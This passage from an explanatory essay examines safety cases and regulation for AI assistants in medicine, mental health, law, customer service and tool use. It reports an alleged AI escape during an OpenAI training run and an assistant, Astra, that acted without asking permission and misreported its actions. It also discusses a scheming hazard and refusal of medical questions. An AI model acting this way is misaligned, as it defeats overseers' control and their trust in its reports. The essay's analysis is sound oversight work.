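The doubt about updates is reasonable. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders currently can't confirm that the system under audit is the one the company is running, or that the test record is complete. For other software, companies can publish a digital fingerprint of each component so that outsiders can compare versions.

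The five sub-claims support the top claim only if the analysts haven't missed a sixth hazard. Even then, if each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%.

A trial could test the top claim more directly, for instance by comparing the assistant with a version that connects people in crisis straight to a human counsellor. Suppose that 2% of people in crisis injure themselves in the following month, and that the two versions are equally safe. Researchers would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, that the assistant raises this rate to 2.4%. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent every week, so the main obstacles would be consent and follow-up.

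A reviewer should reject this case on the evidence published so far. Developers have reported how their assistants reply to simulated users in distress, and the failure rates in long conversations are still too high to support the first sub-claim. They have published almost nothing about what real users did afterwards. A rejected safety case is still useful because the developer can learn from it which studies to do next.

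### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has proposed something like this for an earlier stage of development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

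Bu describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The case covers the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of the run. Someone from outside the training team then looks for weaknesses in the case, writes a dissent and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader each have a veto. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically. Such a rule would have ended the run of 20 September, which California alleges continued for two hours after OpenAI detected an escape.

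Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed this kind of training on 1 October, with stronger safeguards and no internet access. On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

A training run is better suited to a safety case than ChatGPT is, because it has one purpose and a boundary around a known set of computers, trained employees are in charge of it, and stopping it is nearly always safe. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a safety case about containing agents provides little evidence about an assistant's advice to the public.

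Critics doubt that anyone can write a good safety case yet. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes OpenAI's list as far better than present practice, but he doesn't think completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He therefore expects that assessors will rely on unprincipled judgements and that companies under pressure will get their approval anyway. He wants governments to slow AI development now while researchers build a science of risk assessment.

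The Nimrod review supports Westover's fear of rubber-stamp approvals. His argument applies best to models that could cause a catastrophe, where the failures that matter have never happened and the model may undermine the test. It is much easier for a pharmacy to show that its assistant won't exceed a stored maximum dose.

### What a narrower purpose provides

Each of the older practices has its own requirements. Certification needs a specification to test against, and training and licensing need an identifiable operator. Layered safeguards need layers that can fail independently, and incident monitoring needs countable harms. The table shows how far each use of an assistant meets these requirements.

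| Use | Specification | Identifiable operator | Independent layers | Countable harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical assistant for one task | Mostly | Yes, if staff review its work | Yes, such as dose limits and staff | Mostly, through patient records |
| Mental-health treatment | Partly | Only if clinicians supervise | A few | Some, with follow-up |
| Companion | Hardly any | No | A few, such as time limits | Few |
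| Legal research for lawyers | For citations, not for judgement | Yes, the lawyer | Yes, for citations | Yes, for false citations |
| Legal advice for the public | For citations, not for judgement | No | Yes, for citations | Few |
| Customer service | Yes, the company's own policies | Yes, if staff can take over | Yes | Mostly |
| Assistant with tools | For permitted actions, not for goals | Sometimes, the user | Yes, such as spending limits | Yes, if it keeps good logs |
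| General assistant | No | No | Only for some dangers | Few |

### Clinical assistants

In the United States, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to be used to diagnose or treat disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intended use from evidence such as labels, advertising and design, so the same model can be part of a medical device in one company's product and not in another's. If a device needs FDA authorisation before sale, the agency reviews the evidence for its intended use only.

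Congress has exempted some software that advises doctors, as long as they can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach so that the exemption can also cover software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, when only one is medically appropriate. The exemption depends on doctors checking the advice, but in the trials with planted errors, even doctors trained in AI often accepted bad recommendations.

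For products that are updated often, the FDA can also authorise changes in advance. Under a 2022 law, a maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, the result each must reach, and the new risks the changes could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. An assistant that telephones patients after eye surgery might have a plan that allows retraining on more accents, provided that it still recognises at least 99% of urgent symptoms in a fresh set of recordings. The plan couldn't cover adding advice on diabetes, because that would be a new intended use.

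A change plan is the best existing option for software that changes every few weeks, because the maker and the regulator agree on the test before anyone knows the result. But it works only if the maker controls the changes. A company that rents its model needs a contract that forbids the model's developer from replacing it without notice.

*Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, Aftab's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of York, shows what a safety case for a clinical assistant involves. Aftab first classified the ways such assistants fail, including failures caused by the user or the surroundings. He then analysed the hazards, derived safety requirements for the system, the model and its data, and linked them in a safety case.

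One of Aftab's examples is a system that calculates insulin doses for pregnant women with diabetes. Its safety case covers two hazards, a wrong dose and no dose, so refusing to answer is not a safe fallback. His main case study, which he calls Hinata, is a spoken assistant used in National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, whose data include cataract symptoms. Aftab traced each flow of data through Hinata, such as the text of what a patient had said, and asked what would happen if the data were missing, late or wrong. People he interviewed about the case study found the hazards realistic and saw human review as an important safeguard.

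Aftab's interviews suggest that the method finds failures specific to a setting and makes requirements easier to trace, but they can't show that fewer patients came to harm. Hinata's design, as well as its purpose, makes it easier to analyse than ChatGPT. It sorts what a patient says into categories and selects the next action, so an engineer can list what it might do. An engineer couldn't list every reply a language model might compose for the same patients. A hospital using such a model could still write down the correct response to each urgent symptom, have a nurse review the calls, and compare the results with patients' records. The NHS in England already requires both the makers of health software and the organisations that deploy it to produce a safety case.

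### Mental-health and companion products

How the FDA treats a mental-health assistant depends heavily on how its maker describes it. An assistant marketed as a treatment for depression is a medical device, but one marketed as a way to relax can count as a general wellness product, which the FDA mostly leaves alone. The agency had not yet authorised any mental-health device based on generative AI when one of its advisory committees discussed them in November 2025.

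States have begun to fill the gap. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. California's Adam's Law protects children who use companion chatbots, whether or not the companies behind them make health claims.

The rules can also drive out the more careful products. Woebot, an app whose makers had tested it in several trials, closed in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements. Its users could switch to a general assistant that needed no authorisation because it made no medical claims.

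Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the first randomised trial of a generative chatbot for mental-health treatment. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average and anxiety symptoms by 31%. Both improvements were clearly larger than those in the waiting-list group.

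These are good results, but a waiting list is an easy comparison, because people who receive any attention tend to improve more than people who are told to wait. The researchers also read the messages, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The trial is therefore evidence about Therabot when it has a stated purpose, selected users and trained operators, and doesn't show that it would be safe without supervision.

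AI companions are harder to assure, because nobody can specify a good friendship. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 participants, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers had not randomised how much people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The only well-supported safeguards for companions are those that don't require a definition of success, such as time limits and access to a person in a crisis.

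### Legal and other licensed advice

A lawyer who uses an assistant is qualified to check its work and is responsible for its mistakes. Software can look up every citation, so citing cases is one of the few tasks for which an assessor could publish a failure rate. Software can't check in the same way whether the assistant chose the best argument, which takes legal judgement. A member of the public can't supply that judgement and may discover a bad answer only after losing the case.

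New York's Senate Bill 7263 would deal with this by making companies liable. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) describes the version before the Senate in March. The bill would bar a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting the chatbot give substantive advice that, if a human gave it, would count as practising law or another licensed profession without a licence. The proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to someone else. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT, while a clinic would be liable for an assistant it built on OpenAI's model.

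People who suffered harm could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would not be a defence, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. StateScoop reports that the bill passed its committee by six votes to none. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that senators amended it on 26 May and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, where it remained in early September. If it doesn't pass by the end of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

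The bill would give companies a strong reason to be careful and make them consider a purpose that they now disclaim. But it targets all such advice, not just bad advice. A company that had shown its legal assistant to be more accurate than most lawyers would still face lawsuits whenever it erred, so it might prefer to block legal questions altogether. Many people who represent themselves can't afford a lawyer, and a block would deprive them of good answers as well as bad ones. A better version would lower the company's liability if an independent assessor had accepted a safety case for that kind of advice.

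### Customer service

Customer service is the easiest use to assure. The company has written down most of the right answers, its staff can take over, and many mistakes cost a known sum of money. If an assistant misleads one customer in 1,000 and the average mistake costs £50 to put right, mistakes add 5p to the average cost of a conversation. BSI's tests of a finished application suit this use well, because testers can compare the application's answers with the company's documents.

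The company also has to pay for at least some of the errors. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

Customers will raise other subjects even with an assistant built for a narrow purpose. A bank's assistant for overdue loans will sometimes get messages from a customer who has decided to kill himself over his debts. Its safety case has to cover this, but the assistant only needs to recognise when a conversation has left its subject and pass the customer to a trained person, which is much easier than counselling him.

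### Assistants that act with tools

An assistant with tools has no fixed goal, but each action has a definite form, such as a payment or a deleted file. An ordinary program can enforce limits on these actions, and investigators can count violations using a log that the assistant can't alter. But nobody can fully specify what the user meant to allow. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Users who supervise an assistant through its reports also need those reports to be true. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems said Astra wasn't always honest about what it had done.

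Barrett and colleagues worked through a safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants a tool-using AI assistant to write code for robots that work beside people. They chose scheming as the hazard, in which a model secretly works against the people overseeing it. One argument was that the company could shut the assistant down once it noticed a problem. They raised three challenges to this argument. Time would pass between detection and response, the assistant might become more capable while the company still relied on the old case, and some of its code might already be in robots that customers had bought.

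RobotCorp would have found the work easier with a safety case for the model itself that listed the assumptions under which the case holds, as a chip maker's safety manual does. According to Barrett and colleagues, the developers of the most advanced models don't currently give their customers such a safety case.

### The reply from developers of general assistants

Developers of general assistants can reply that their products are useful because they are broad. Someone with a frightening letter from a hospital may need a translation, an explanation of the diagnosis, help with the insurance form and some comfort, all in one conversation. Four separately certified assistants would each handle only part of the problem. Users also don't choose products by their legal category. If general assistants refused every medical or emotional question, many people would turn to worse sources or get no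 help at all.

Usage data support this reply. Chatterji and colleagues found that 5.7% of ChatGPT messages in their sample concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. At 18 billion messages a week, that is about 1 billion messages in the first group and 340 million in the second. In January 2026 OpenAI said more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. In an American survey published in 2025, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous.

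The same figures weaken the claim that health isn't one of the product's purposes. In January 2026, OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT that can connect to users' medical records, and described it as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A company that counts 40 million health users a day can foresee that many will use the answers for those purposes. A rule based on foreseeable use would make the developer responsible for a use once it became common and dangerous enough, even if the developer had disclaimed it.

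The developer could then keep the general product and write a separate safety case for each of these uses. When a conversation turned to medicine, the assistant would switch to a mode with stricter instructions, a table of maximum doses and a route to a nurse. An assessor could examine that mode for its stated purpose. The switch is the weak point, because some questions don't look medical. "How many of these can I have before work?" may be about coffees or sleeping pills. The developer would also have no safety case for uses that nobody had thought of, so the engineers' objection still applies to those.

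### Evidence that would settle the dispute

If the engineers are right, analysts should be much better at foreseeing the serious hazards of a narrow assistant than of a general one. Researchers could test this by having two teams separately list the hazards of each product and sealing the lists for a year. They would then check what share of each product's serious incidents that year appeared on either team's list. If the lists covered 95% of the incidents for a clinical assistant but only half for a general one, regulators would have good reason to demand a stated purpose. If the shares were similar, breadth would matter less than the engineers believe.

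The teams could compare their lists to get a first indication of how many hazards they had missed, without waiting a year. If one team found 80 hazards and the other 75, with 60 on both lists, the formula for comparing a classifier's findings with users' reports would give an estimated total of 100. Together the teams would have found 95, leaving about five that neither had thought of. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the obvious hazards.

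The developers' claim about refusals needs a different trial. Researchers would recruit people who already ask a general assistant about their health and randomly assign them to the ordinary product, a version with a separately assessed medical mode, or one that refuses medical questions and refers them to a doctor. For several months they would record what participants did next, such as seeing a doctor, using another chatbot or doing nothing, and doctors would judge whether any had been harmed. If the group whose questions were refused did worse, regulators should stop treating refusal as the cautious choice. If the group with the medical mode did better than the group with the ordinary product, developers could no longer argue that assurance for a stated purpose would deprive users of the benefits of a general assistant.
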